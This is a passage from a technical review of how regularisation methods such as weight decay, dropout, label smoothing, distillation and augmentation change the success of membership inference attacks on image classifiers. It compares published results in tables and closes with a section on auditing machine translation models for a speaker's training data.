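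Dropout makes it harder for a network to store a single record in a particular combination of units, but different units can still each learn a pattern that many records share. The loss on members therefore stays higher than it would without dropout, while the loss on non-members may rise little or even fall.

Early stopping relies on the order in which a model learns. Records that share a pattern push the parameters in the same direction, so the model tends to learn common patterns early and the peculiarities of individual records later. *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, 2022) plots the losses of 20 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. As training went on, losses generally fell for both members and non-members, but they fell faster for members, so a loss threshold separated the two groups more and more easily.

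The effect on the model's own accuracy depends on how strong the regularisation is. Shokri and colleagues trained neural networks on purchase and hospital records, with 100 classes in each case, and varied the L2 penalty:

| λ | Purchases: test accuracy | Purchases: attack accuracy | Hospital: test accuracy | Hospital: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| 0.0001 | 68% | 87% | 56% | 80% |
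| 0.0005 | Not reported | Not reported | 57% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 72% | 77% | 56% | 66% |
| 0.005 | Not reported | Not reported | 35% | 52% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 53% | Not reported | Not reported |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.001 made the purchase model six percentage points more accurate and the attack 15 points less accurate. Beyond that, the model began to underfit, failing to learn patterns that would have helped on new records. Attack accuracy continued to fall, but by the time it was close to chance, test accuracy had dropped from its peak by nine points for the purchase model and 22 for the hospital model. If λ rose without limit, a classifier would eventually give nearly the same output for every record, which would reveal nothing about membership but make the classifier useless.

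The regularisation strength that gives the best test accuracy therefore differs from the one that gives the lowest attack accuracy. With each model at its best test accuracy, the attack was still 77% accurate against the purchase model and 73% accurate against the hospital model.

### What a small gap can leave behind

Yeom and colleagues' theorem describes the advantage of one attack. Closing the gap reduces that attack to chance, but other attacks may use a different signal. Suppose a classifier with three classes typically returns (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for members and (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) for non-members, with the correct class first. Every predicted label is correct and the losses are identical, so the accuracy and loss gaps are both zero. An attacker who sees the full vectors can still tell the two groups apart, because the remaining probability is spread more evenly for members. Label smoothing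 could plausibly create such a signal, since it trains the model to spread the remaining probability evenly on training records.

Loss can also change a lot while accuracy barely changes. When Tan and colleagues trained networks for more epochs, the attacker's advantage sometimes kept rising after test error had stopped changing. The networks made no more mistakes on unseen records than before, but their losses on members and non-members were still moving apart, which a developer tracking only test accuracy would have missed.

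Leakage also depends on the type of model. On the 100-class purchase data, Google's model leaked the most, although its accuracy gap was only 34 percentage points, compared with 47 and 50 for the two models from Amazon's service. Shokri and colleagues concluded that greater overfitting means greater leakage only among models of the same type, and that a model's structure also affects how much it leaks.

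A model can leak membership without overfitting if its training algorithm is malicious. For every training record, one such algorithm adds three more, whose inputs and labels look random but can be calculated from the original with secret keys. An attacker who has the keys can generate the same three inputs for any candidate record and check whether the target model returns the matching labels. *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms* reports that this attack reached an advantage of at least 98% against sufficiently large image classifiers. The added records lowered the classifiers' accuracy by between 1.4 and 4.7 percentage points. The handwritten-digit classifier had a generalisation gap of less than two points and leaked as much as the CIFAR-100 classifier, whose gap was about 80.

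This sabotage settles the logical question but gives no idea of how much an honestly trained model leaks when it generalises well.

### Unusual records

Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, looked for leakage in honestly trained models with little overfitting. They searched for outliers, which they expected to be the most exposed records, and attacked only those. Using a test similar to offline LiRA, they inferred that an outlier was a member if the target model's output on it would have been very unlikely from a model trained without it.

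The attack selected 16 of 20,000 images of handwritten digits and inferred their presence in 74% of the models, with a precision of 93%. The results on other data were weaker. For five patients in a cancer dataset, the attack succeeded in only 3.2% of the models, with a precision of 89%. For 13 people in the census income data, it succeeded in 5.2% of the models, with a precision of 74%. These models exposed very few records, and often only occasionally, but when the attack labelled one of the selected patients a member, it was usually right.

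This would barely show in overall attack accuracy. If an attack identified those 16 images perfectly and guessed at random on the other 19,984, its accuracy would be 50.04%.

Long and colleagues attribute the leakage to what they call unique influence. A record is exposed if adding it to the training data changes the model's outputs in a way that other records would not. The change may even appear in outputs on other inputs. For one person in the census data, querying the person's own record never revealed membership, but querying other, carefully chosen records revealed it in about 15% of the models, with no false alarms. Regularisation can suppress the noise that a record adds, but the model may need some of what it learned from that record to make good predictions. With an L2 coefficient of 0.01, the attack could still identify one digit image as a training record in 34% of the models,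 with 100% precision.

A theorem from Tan and colleagues shows how much one record can change its own prediction. It concerns logistic regression, a simple two-class model, with an L2 penalty (also known as a ridge penalty). The model gives each record a score, which is the logarithm of the odds that the label is 1. For large datasets with normally distributed features, the score behaves as follows:

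score if a member = score if not a member + γ × (label − predicted probability if a member)

The label is 0 or 1, and γ is a positive number that depends on the data and the strength of the penalty. Training on a record therefore moves its score towards its label, and moves it most when the remaining error is largest.

In this example, γ = 1 and two records have label 1. A model trained without the first record gives the correct label a probability of 99%. Training on that record raises the score by only 0.01, and the probability stays at 99%. A model trained without the second record gives the correct label a probability of just 5%. Training on that record raises the score by 0.89 and the probability to about 11%. The model still misclassifies the second record, so the gap attack would label it a non-member. LiRA, which tests each record separately, has a much better chance of detecting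 the change.

A smaller γ would shrink both changes, but the second record's change would still be larger. Tan and colleagues leave open which combinations of loss, regulariser and data give a small γ.

### What theory says about strength

The accuracy gap sets a minimum for the best attack, but a developer would also like to know the maximum. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2020), in *An Extension of Fano's Inequality for Characterizing Model Susceptibility to Membership Inference*, derived a limit from mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose an attacker must decide which of N candidate records were in the training set. Then

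probability of more than α mistakes ≥ (H − I − 1 − log₂V) ÷ (N − log₂V)

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about the training set before the attack, and I is the mutual information between the training data and the model's outputs. V is the number of ways to make at most α mistakes among N records.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and a fair coin toss decides whether each is in the training set. Then H is 1,000 bits. For α = 0, V is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If the outputs reveal 900 bits, the attacker has at least a 9.9% chance of making at least one mistake. If regularisation cuts this to 500 bits, the chance is at least 49.9%. This guarantee is weak, because it counts an attacker who gets 999 records right and one wrong as having made a mistake.

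Mutual information may be more useful as a measure of relative risk. On three image datasets, Jha and colleagues found that their estimate of it correlated with attack success, with coefficients between 0.955 and 0.996. However, the bound does not contain λ or any other regularisation setting, so a developer would have to measure how each setting changes the mutual information.

Tan and colleagues studied ridge penalties in logistic regression by calculating the advantage of the best possible attacker who queries the model once and knows the record's true label. In the setting they studied, a stronger penalty reduced that advantage, but beyond a certain point it also made the model less accurate. They also proved that a penalty of fixed strength offers less and less protection as the model grows. Under broad conditions, the advantage of an attack with any fixed loss threshold approaches 100%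 as the number of parameters per training record increases without limit.

A ridge penalty can even help the attacker. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) studied linear regression with normally distributed data and far more parameters than training records. The attacker sees the record's features and the model's prediction, but not the true label. In this setting, a stronger penalty increased the best possible attacker's advantage.

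Without a penalty, a model with ten parameters per training record fits its training data perfectly, so its predictions on members vary as much as the labels. With as much noise as signal in the labels, that is a standard deviation of about 1.41. Its predictions on non-members stay closer to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.47 by the paper's formula. An attacker who answers "member" when the prediction is more than about 0.74 from zero has an advantage of roughly 48%. A ridge penalty shrinks the predictions on both groups, but proportionately more on non-members, which makes the groups easier to distinguish. If it shrank both by the same factor, the attacker could scale the predictions back up and do just as well.

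This result depends on the attacker not knowing the label. An attacker who knew it would not need such statistics against the unpenalised model, because a loss of exactly zero would identify every member. A ridge penalty leaves some loss on the training records, which removes that signal. The same penalty can therefore hinder an attacker who knows the label while helping one who does not.

A larger model can, however, be more accurate than a smaller one without leaking more, if its training stops early enough. Tan and colleagues trained networks of different widths on purchase records and on CIFAR-10, and attacked them with a separate loss threshold for each record. When they stopped training at the best accuracy on held-out validation data, wider networks were generally more accurate but leaked more. They then stopped each network when the attacker reached the same advantage. The wider networks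 reached it in fewer epochs and made fewer errors on unseen records. They suggest that large networks learn the general structure of the data even faster than they memorise individual records, so stopping early preserves more of what is useful. They do not claim that this holds for every model or regulariser, and they advise against relying on early stopping alone to protect privacy.

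## How does regularisation strength change attack accuracy on image classifiers?

The first test of regularisation as a defence used tables of purchase and hospital records rather than images. Shokri and colleagues compared an L2 penalty with several ways of making a model's output less informative. Returning only the three highest probabilities did not change the attack's accuracy. Rounding each probability to one decimal place lowered it from 92% to 89% on purchases and from 83% to 81% on hospital stays, and flattening the probabilities with a temperature of 20 lowered it to 84% and 76%. An L2 penalty with λ = 0.001 weakened the attack more than any of these and also made both classifiers more accurate. Returning only the predicted label weakened the attack more than this penalty on purchases but less on hospital stays.

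Salem and colleagues applied 50% dropout to a classifier of CIFAR-100 photographs. They assumed that the attacker knew about the dropout and trained the shadow model with the same rate. The attack's precision fell from 95% to 61% and its recall from 95% to 60%, which means its accuracy fell from 95% to about 61%. The classifier's own accuracy fell only from 22% to 21%, but it was already poor without dropout.

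Dropout did not protect every classifier. It barely affected the attack on a classifier of newsgroup messages. On the classifier of handwritten digits, it raised the recall of the simpler attack that uses only the highest probability.

Salem and colleagues varied the dropout rate only on the 100-class purchase data. A rate of 50% cut attack accuracy from about 88% to 64%, and a rate of 75% in both layers cut it to about 53%. The classifier was most accurate at intermediate rates, much as Shokri and colleagues had found with intermediate values of λ.

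### Eight regularisers and two attacks

Kaya and colleagues compared eight regularisers on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They trained convolutional networks for 30 epochs each, with four layers for Fashion-MNIST, seven for CIFAR-10 and nine for CIFAR-100.

The regularisation methods tested were weight decay, early stopping, ordinary dropout, label smoothing, distillation, random cropping, spatial dropout and Gaussian noise, which adds random variation to the pixels.

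A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each pattern it detects, and neighbouring values tend to be similar. Ordinary dropout switches off single values, so the network can often recover the missing information from their neighbours. Spatial dropout switches off whole grids, which removes the neighbouring values too.

Any regulariser can defeat an attack if it is strong enough to ruin the model, so Kaya and colleagues tested each one at three settings. The first gave the model its best accuracy on unseen images. The other two minimised the attacker's advantage while reducing the model's accuracy by less than 5% and less than 15%, relative to the model without regularisation. They chose these settings using only the loss-threshold attack, then ran the learned attack, which classifies confidence vectors, against the same models.

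Their attacker had some of the target model's real members and non-members, and so could learn from the target itself. This made the attacker stronger than one with shadow models, who has to learn from imitations and assume that the target behaves in the same way. However, when a regulariser altered the images or labels, their attacker was at a disadvantage because they knew only the original data.

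### Weight decay: one attack weakens while the other improves

Kaya and colleagues found that weight decay with λ = 0.0005 on CIFAR-10 reduced the loss-threshold attack's advantage from 35.8% to 29.7%, equivalent to a fall in attack accuracy from 67.9% to 64.9%. The same setting increased the learned attack's advantage from 18.5% to 25.1%, equivalent to a rise in accuracy from about 59.3% to 62.6%.

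The table shows the results for all three datasets, converted in the same way. The first row for each dataset is the baseline, with a negligible weight decay of 0.000001.

| Dataset | λ | Model's test accuracy | Loss-threshold attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.000001 | 92.6% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0001 | 92.7% | 54.8% | 54.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 91.2% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
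| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 84.2% | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.000001 | 81.9% | 67.9% | 59.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 82.7% | 64.9% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 71.0% | 53.3% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.000001 | 57.3% | 84.5% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 55.9% | 77.9% | 81.6% |

Strong weight decay (λ) brought both the loss-threshold attack and the learned attack close to chance on CIFAR-10, but the model lost 13.3% of its accuracy, or nearly 11 percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, a tenth of that λ almost eliminated both attacks and reduced model accuracy by about 1.4 points. CIFAR-100 was much harder to protect. Even when the model was allowed to lose up to 15% of its accuracy, the best setting against the loss-threshold attack was still λ = 0.0005, which left that attack 77.9% accurate and made the learned attack more accurate than it was without weight decay.

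Kaya and colleagues do not explain why moderate weight decay helped the learned attack. The reason may be that the attacks use different information. The loss-threshold attacker knows the correct class, but the learned attack uses only the confidence vector. Suppose an unregularised classifier gives members a probability of 0.999 on the correct class, and gives a photograph of a cat from outside the training set a probability of 0.99 on "dog". The loss on the photograph is large, so the loss-threshold attack correctly labels it a non-member. The learned attack receives only a very confident prediction, which resembles the prediction for a member.

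Moderate weight decay might lower the probability of "dog" for the cat photograph to 0.80, while members still get 0.98 on the correct class. The learned attack can now distinguish the photograph from a member. The loss-threshold attack does not improve here, because it already classified the photograph correctly. It may also make new mistakes, because its threshold, the average training loss, has risen from about 0.001 to 0.02. A non-member with 0.985 on the correct class has a loss of about 0.015, which is now below the threshold, so the attack would mistake it for a member.

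With much stronger weight decay, the model can no longer fit its training photographs closely. Its confidence on members drops towards its confidence on non-members, leaving both attacks little difference to exploit. This would explain the rise and fall in the learned attack's accuracy, but testing it would require the confidence vectors.

The same thing happened with other regularisers. At the settings that gave the best model accuracy on CIFAR-10, six of the eight increased the learned attack's advantage. Dropout raised attack accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points, and weight decay raised it the most. Only random cropping reduced the attack's advantage. Early stopping made no difference because the most accurate model trained for all 30 epochs.

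### Which regularisers worked best

The next table shows all eight regularisers on CIFAR-10, again as attack accuracies, with the model's test accuracy beside them.

| Regulariser | Test accuracy (5% limit) | Loss-threshold attack | Learned attack | Test accuracy (15% limit) | Loss-threshold attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 67.9% | 59.3% | 81.9% | 67.9% | 59.3% |
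| Random cropping | 78.9% | 51.3% | 52.5% | 75.6% | 51.1% | 52.0% |
| Distillation | 79.9% | 53.9% | 50.0% | 75.2% | 52.7% | 50.0% |
| Spatial dropout | 81.4% | 57.2% | 55.9% | 71.3% | 51.4% | 51.0% |
| Label smoothing | 82.9% | 62.4% | 62.3% | 73.6% | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| Dropout | 79.1% | 62.9% | 57.7% | 74.3% | 56.6% | 55.3% |
| Early stopping | 79.1% | 63.4% | 57.3% | 70.5% | 52.8% | 52.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 78.5% | 64.1% | 57.5% | 72.8% | 59.9% | 55.3% |
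| Weight decay | 82.7% | 64.9% | 62.6% | 71.0% | 53.3% | 50.7% |

Random cropping and distillation did best. Stronger cropping brought the accuracy of both attacks to within three percentage points of chance and lowered model accuracy by three points. Gentle cropping gave the best model accuracy, 84.8%, so a developer would want some cropping even without any concern for privacy. It also reduced the accuracy of the loss-threshold attack to 59.2% and that of the learned attack to 56.3%.

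Distillation reduced the learned attack's accuracy only at high temperatures. At T = 5, which gave the best model accuracy, the attack was 60.5% accurate, slightly better than against the baseline. At T = 25 it was no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, T = 3 raised the learned attack's accuracy from 75.0% to 80.9%, while T = 50 lowered it to 50.1%. The loss-threshold attack was still 60.8% accurate at T = 50, and doubling the temperature to 100 lowered this only to 60.7% and reduced model accuracy further. Kaya and colleagues also found that, even when both attacks did poorly, a distilled model's training images could remain distinguishable from other images by how much each had to change before the model became confident about it.

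Spatial dropout was much more effective than ordinary dropout at reducing attack accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it cut the loss-threshold attack's accuracy to 57.2% and lowered model accuracy by only half a percentage point. Ordinary dropout left the attack at 62.9% and lowered model accuracy by nearly three points. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100 under the 5% limit, where the attack was 66.2% accurate with spatial dropout and 81.8% with ordinary dropout.

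Early stopping weakened the attacks less than cropping did for the same loss of model accuracy, but its effect was predictable. Stopping the CIFAR-10 model after 20 epochs weakened both attacks a little, and stopping after two weakened them a great deal. On CIFAR-100, stopping after ten epochs reduced the accuracy of the loss-threshold attack to 73.0% and that of the learned attack to 67.0%, while the model lost 10.3% of its own accuracy in relative terms. No early-stopping setting in the published tables improved either attack. Gaussian noise worked well only on Fashion-MNIST, because on the harder tasks enough noise to confuse the attacker also harmed the model too much.

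The difficulty of the task mattered as much as the choice of regulariser. Under the 5% limit, the eight regularisers reduced the loss-threshold attack's advantage by an average of 82% on Fashion-MNIST, 44% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, attack accuracy fell from 84.5% to an average of about 72%. Raising the limit to 15% lowered that average only to about 70%. When each regulariser was set to maximise model accuracy, average attack accuracy was about 80%.

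These averages depend on which regularisers Kaya and colleagues tested, and on one family of small networks trained for a fixed number of epochs. Comparisons between regularisers on the same network are more useful, because the target and attackers were the same for each regulariser.

### Why label smoothing can help the attacker

Label smoothing produced the largest increase in the learned attack's advantage. On CIFAR-100, a smoothing strength of 0.5 raised that advantage by 59% and the attack's accuracy from 75.0% to 89.6%, which is higher than either the learned attack or the loss-threshold attack achieved against the unregularised model. The same smoothing raised the model's test accuracy from 57.3% to 60.7% and reduced the loss-threshold attack's accuracy from 84.5% to 73.4%, so a developer who looked only at those figures would have missed the increased privacy risk.

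Kaya and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the smoothed labels. It learns to divide the leftover probability evenly among the wrong classes, and it does this better for the photographs it trained on than for new ones, where the leftover probability still reflects how much each wrong class resembles the photograph. The learned attack can use this difference, but the loss-threshold attack can't.

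Very strong smoothing eventually made the learned attack ineffective on the easier datasets. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell to chance at a strength of 0.99, but the loss-threshold attack was still 59.6% accurate and the model had lost about eight points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the learned attack was 80.8% accurate even at a strength of 0.95, which was higher than without smoothing.

Later work supports the finding. Kaya and Dumitraş (2021), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?*, report that label smoothing consistently increased the risk of membership inference across three image-classification tasks. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) also found that label smoothing made a model more vulnerable and reduced its test accuracy from 87.9% to 86.5%.

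### Combining regularisers

Because raising the distillation temperature from 50 to 100 achieved so little on CIFAR-100, Kaya and colleagues tried combining distillation with the other regularisers. They also combined random cropping with the others. For each regulariser, they used the setting that had worked best alone under the 5% limit.

| Combination on CIFAR-100 | Relative loss of model accuracy | Loss-threshold attack accuracy |
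|---|---|---|
| Distillation, T = 50 | 4.2% | 60.8% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 6.1% | 60.7% |
| Distillation and label smoothing | 2.5% | 60.9% |
| Distillation and spatial dropout | 10.0% | 53.5% |
| Distillation and random cropping | 10.1% | 52.4% |
| Distillation and weight decay | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Random cropping, strength 16 | 4.4% | 57.0% |
| Random cropping, strength 20 | 5.9% | 54.5% |
| Random cropping and weight decay | 5.8% | 55.3% |
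| Random cropping and early stopping | 24.9% | 52.7% |
| Random cropping and spatial dropout | 31.4% | 51.4% |

Distillation benefited most from being combined with other regularisers. Adding cropping or spatial dropout reduced the accuracy of the loss-threshold attack by seven or eight points, whereas raising the temperature had not. The learned attack was already near chance with distillation alone and fell to chance in every combination. Adding label smoothing did not reintroduce the membership signal that smoothing creates when used alone, and it reduced the drop in model accuracy from 4.2% to 2.5%.

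Cropping benefited less from being combined with other regularisers. Stronger cropping alone reduced the loss-threshold attack's accuracy to 54.5%, with a relative loss in model accuracy of 5.9%. Most combinations either did no better against the attack or reduced model accuracy far more. Cropping with distillation lowered the attack's accuracy by another two points but increased the relative loss in model accuracy by four points. Weight decay with distillation came close to defeating both attacks, but the model lost nearly half of its accuracy.

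Early stopping can interfere with another regulariser. Distillation speeds up learning, so stopping after five epochs rather than 30 raised the model's relative accuracy loss only to 8%. Aggressive cropping slows learning because it removes random parts of every picture, and stopping after five epochs raised the loss to 46%. The loss was 4.4% with cropping alone, 1.1% with stopping after 15 epochs alone, and 24.9% with both. A developer who combines regularisers would need to tune them together. These experiments did not do so, and a joint search might find better combinations than any in the table.

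### When the attacker also uses augmentation

Random cropping seems to be a less reliable defence when the attacker knows about it. A model trained with heavy cropping may rarely have been trained on the full photograph, so an attacker who submits only the original may get a weak signal. An attacker who also submits cropped copies tests the model on inputs closer to its training images.

*How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) proposes an attack that makes one membership decision about a whole set of altered copies of a photograph. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack was 70.1% accurate, compared with 61.9% for the previous best method. Carlini and colleagues later improved the results of their LiRA attack similarly, by querying the target model with shifted and mirrored copies.

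The eight-point difference is large compared with the CIFAR-10 results above. Cropping may still offer some protection, because the 70.1% comes from a different network from Kaya and colleagues', and the attack might have been even more accurate if that network had been trained without augmentation. But the 51.3% accuracy under heavy cropping is for an attacker who made no use of the augmentation, and a better-informed attacker might well exceed it.

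*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) reports that data augmentation can increase leakage when the attacker sees only predicted labels. It lists strong L2 regularisation among the few effective defences.

Kaya and Dumitraş later tested seven augmentation methods on three image-classification tasks. They concluded that augmentation chosen to improve a model's accuracy did not reduce the risk of membership inference, and that augmentation strong enough to reduce it made the model less accurate. This is less favourable than the 2020 results, in which mild cropping made the CIFAR-10 model more accurate and both attacks weaker. Kaya and Dumitraş also compared how different methods changed the losses on individual records, and found that strong augmentation had a similar effect to training for less time. If that is the main reason it works, a developer could get some of the same protection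 by stopping training early, without designing an augmentation scheme.

### Fixed settings and on-off comparisons

Some later studies compare models with and without a regulariser rather than varying its strength. In *On the utility and protection of optimization with differential privacy*, Lomurno and Matteucci (2022) trained a small convolutional network with an L2 penalty of 0.02 on its last layer, a dropout rate of 20%, or both. They ran a confidence-threshold attack and a shadow-model attack, and reported the AUC of whichever worked better, where 0.5 is chance.

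| Dataset | No regularisation | L2 | Dropout | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.689 | 0.619 | 0.571 | 0.551 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.738 | 0.567 | 0.614 | 0.555 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.642 | 0.564 | 0.552 | 0.575 |

Dropout and the L2 penalty each lowered attack accuracy on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, dropout also raised the model's test accuracy from 66.4% to 69.2%, while the L2 penalty lowered it to 64.9%. Combining them lowered attack accuracy the most on CIFAR-10 and the digits, but on Fashion-MNIST the combination lowered it less than either one alone.

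Surprisingly, the attack did better on the unregularised handwritten-digit model than on the CIFAR-10 model. The digit model was 99.2% accurate on unseen digits, so the gap between its training and test accuracy was less than one percentage point. Shokri and colleagues' earlier attack on a digit classifier had been barely better than guessing. The newer attack must have relied almost entirely on the confidence vectors rather than on the model's mistakes.

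The master's thesis *Understanding Privacy Threats in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* (Gardikis, 2025) reports even larger effects from combining dropout and early stopping. With one shadow model, the attack's AUC against a CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 0.823 to 0.559. In a harder setting, where the attacker saw only the target's predicted labels and used them to train an imitation, the AUC fell from 0.771 to 0.605 on CIFAR-10 but barely changed on a dataset of colon-tissue images, where it was 0.647 without regularisation and 0.649 with it.

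The thesis deserves less weight than the larger comparisons. It reports a single final run for each configuration, so readers cannot tell how much the results vary by chance. It also never tests dropout and early stopping separately, and in one CIFAR-10 comparison the regularised model also had a different architecture.

Gardikis's accuracy figures show that a low AUC does not rule out leakage. On a small set of retinal photographs, dropout and early stopping reduced the AUC of a confidence-threshold attack from 0.79 to 0.65. The model without regularisation was 92.75% accurate on members and 51.75% accurate on non-members, while the regularised model was 91% and 49% accurate. An attacker who called every correctly classified photograph a member would be right 70.5% of the time against the first model and 71% against the second, so regularisation did nothing against this simpler attack.

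### Recent sweeps of weight decay

The pattern that Kaya and colleagues found with weight decay also appears in more accurate classifiers. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* started with a model that was 99.97% accurate on its training data and 87.9% accurate on unseen data. An L2 penalty of λ = 0.0005 raised test accuracy to 91.5%. At λ = 0.001, test accuracy was 89.6% and the attacker's advantage was 20.5%, equivalent to an attack accuracy of about 60%. At λ = 0.005, the advantage was only 0.8%, but the model's accuracy fell to 59.7%. There may be a useful compromise between the last two settings, but the paper tested too few values to find it.

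*Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) studies attackers whose own data lack some of the target's classes. On CIFAR-100, stronger weight decay (an L2 penalty) weakened both the loss-threshold attack and a newer attack that uses quantile regression to set a threshold for each record. But as weight decay increased, the model's test accuracy dropped from 76% to 65% and then to 55%. The paper concludes that a penalty strong enough to protect the model is generally impractical.

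The best weight decay coefficient, λ, varies between experiments. *AugMixCloak* (2025), which proposes a defence based on transforming images, searched values from 0 to 0.01 for the most protective weight decay to compare with its own method. It selected 0.003 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for Fashion-MNIST. Kaya and colleagues used 0.1 on both datasets for their strongest protection, and their CIFAR-10 model lost less accuracy at that value than the model in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* lost at 0.005.

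A value of λ therefore can't be copied from one paper to another. Its effect depends on the network, the length of training, which layers the penalty covers and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). For example, weight decay and an L2 penalty are equivalent under plain stochastic gradient descent, but not under every optimiser. Developers have to test a range of values themselves, measuring model accuracy and attack accuracy at each one.

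### Newer attacks and larger networks

Small amounts of weight decay do little against some newer attacks. *ImpMIA* (2025) infers membership using a theory about the solutions that neural-network training tends to reach. On CIFAR-10, its attack had an AUC of 0.81 both without weight decay and with a standard value of 0.0001. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it found 2.93% of members without weight decay and 2.76% with it. The comparison doesn't cover stronger weight decay, but developers might use this low setting by default and assume it helps.

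In one experiment on a larger network, regularisation reduced leakage only when the network was trained from scratch. Gardikis trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers, on CIFAR-100 from scratch. A confidence-threshold attack had an AUC of 0.84, which dropout and early stopping reduced to 0.54 while lowering test accuracy from 54.3% to 48.1%. He also took a version already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and kept most of its parameters fixed while training it on CIFAR-100. The AUC for this version was 0.52 with or without regularisation, and test accuracy was about 60%.

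Starting from a pretrained network may therefore protect the new training data better than regularising a network trained from scratch, and also give higher accuracy. The pretrained model still leaked more than its AUC indicates. Without regularisation, it was 73.8% accurate on members and 59.9% on non-members, so the simplest attack would be about 57% accurate. Dropout and early stopping narrowed this gap, which would lower the attack's accuracy to about 54%.

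The largest model in these experiments is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them together. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained one on ImageNet and attacked it with a classifier that took the model's raw class scores as input. A new regulariser designed to limit memorisation lowered the attack's accuracy from 64.3% to 62.3% at the strength that gave the best performance on unseen images.

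That two-point fall is much larger than the reported variation, which was less than 0.1 points across three models with five attack models each. But it may overstate the protection, because the attack classifier was trained on the original model's scores. If "original model" means the one without the new regulariser, an attacker who trained on a regularised model's scores might recover some of the lost accuracy.

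## How is membership inferred from a machine translation model?

An image classifier returns one confidence vector for each photograph. A translation model chooses each word from its whole vocabulary, and its output varies in length. A typical translation service returns only the finished text, which gives an attacker far less information than an image classifier does. If the service also reveals the probabilities behind each word, the attacker has far more.

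### What a translation model outputs

A neural translation model usually has two parts. The encoder converts the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent its words in context. The decoder writes the translation one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, it uses the encoder's numbers and the tokens before that position to give every token in the vocabulary a probability. The probability of a translation e₁, e₂, …, eₘ of a source sentence f is the product of these:

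P(e | f) = P(e₁ | f) × P(e₂ | e₁, f) × … × P(eₘ | e₁, …, eₘ₋₁, f)

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this product, which equals the sum of the cross-entropy losses at each position. Each position is like a classification with thousands of classes, so a ten-word translation has ten confidence vectors. But no service could list the probability of every possible translation, because a vocabulary of 5,000 words gives about 10³⁷ sequences of ten words.

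An attacker who sees only text can compare it with a known translation, the reference. The usual measure of similarity is BLEU, which counts the sequences of one, two, three and four words that also occur in the reference:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here pₙ is the share of the translation's n-word sequences that match the reference. The brevity penalty lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the reference, and is 1 otherwise. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

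Suppose the reference is "the committee approved the new budget yesterday" and the model writes "adopted" instead of "approved". The shares of the model's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that appear in the reference are 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, and BLEU is about 49, although the translation is good. A model may also translate a training sentence in different words from the reference, or match the reference for a sentence it has never seen. BLEU is therefore a much noisier sign of membership than the loss.

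The attacker must also decide whether to test for the membership of one sentence, a document, everything a person has written or a whole corpus. For example, the owner of a licensed collection of translations may want to know whether a company trained on it without permission, and doesn't need an answer for each sentence.

### Auditing one speaker's words

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *The Natural Auditor*, tested whether a model had been trained on a particular person's text. Their translation experiments used English–French transcripts of TED talks, with about 117 sentences per talk. They trained the target model on text from 300 speakers and tried to distinguish these speakers from 300 others.

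The auditor, who plays the attacker's role, has each sentence and its reference translation, and looks up how highly the model ranks the correct word at each position. For "I love you", translated as "Je t'aime", the model might rank "Je" second and "t'aime" 213th. The auditor collects the ranks from all the speaker's sentences and counts how many fall into each of several ranges. These counts form a histogram whose length is the same no matter how much the speaker said.

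The auditor then follows the shadow-model procedure, using five shadow models trained on other speakers' data and a linear classifier as the attack model. When the translation model returned its full ranking of 5,000 words at each position, the audit classified every speaker correctly. The table shows the results when it returned fewer words.

| Ranked words returned per position | Audit accuracy, shadow models trained on TED talks | AUC | Audit accuracy, shadow models trained on European Parliament proceedings |
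|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3% | 0.785 | 72.3% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 0.880 | 80.5% |
| 50 | 92.8% | 0.973 | 92.5% |
| 500 | 97.2% | 0.988 | 97.0% |

The auditor did not need shadow data from the same source as the target model's training data. Parliamentary proceedings worked as well as TED talks, even though Song and Shmatikov had to divide them at random among artificial users.

An auditor who sees only one word per position learns only which words the model predicted correctly. The target predicted 58.7% of words correctly in its training data and 53.5% in unseen talks, so a gap attack on a single word would be about 52.6% accurate. Counting correct words across a speaker's sentences raised accuracy to 72.3%, and the remaining gain came from the ranks of the other words.

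Rare words were the most useful for inferring membership. The model gave common words nearly the same probabilities in training and unseen text, but gave less common words higher probabilities in the training text. Training might move a rare word from 2,000th to 200th in the model's ranking, which changes the histogram but leaves the model's first choice, and so its accuracy, unchanged.

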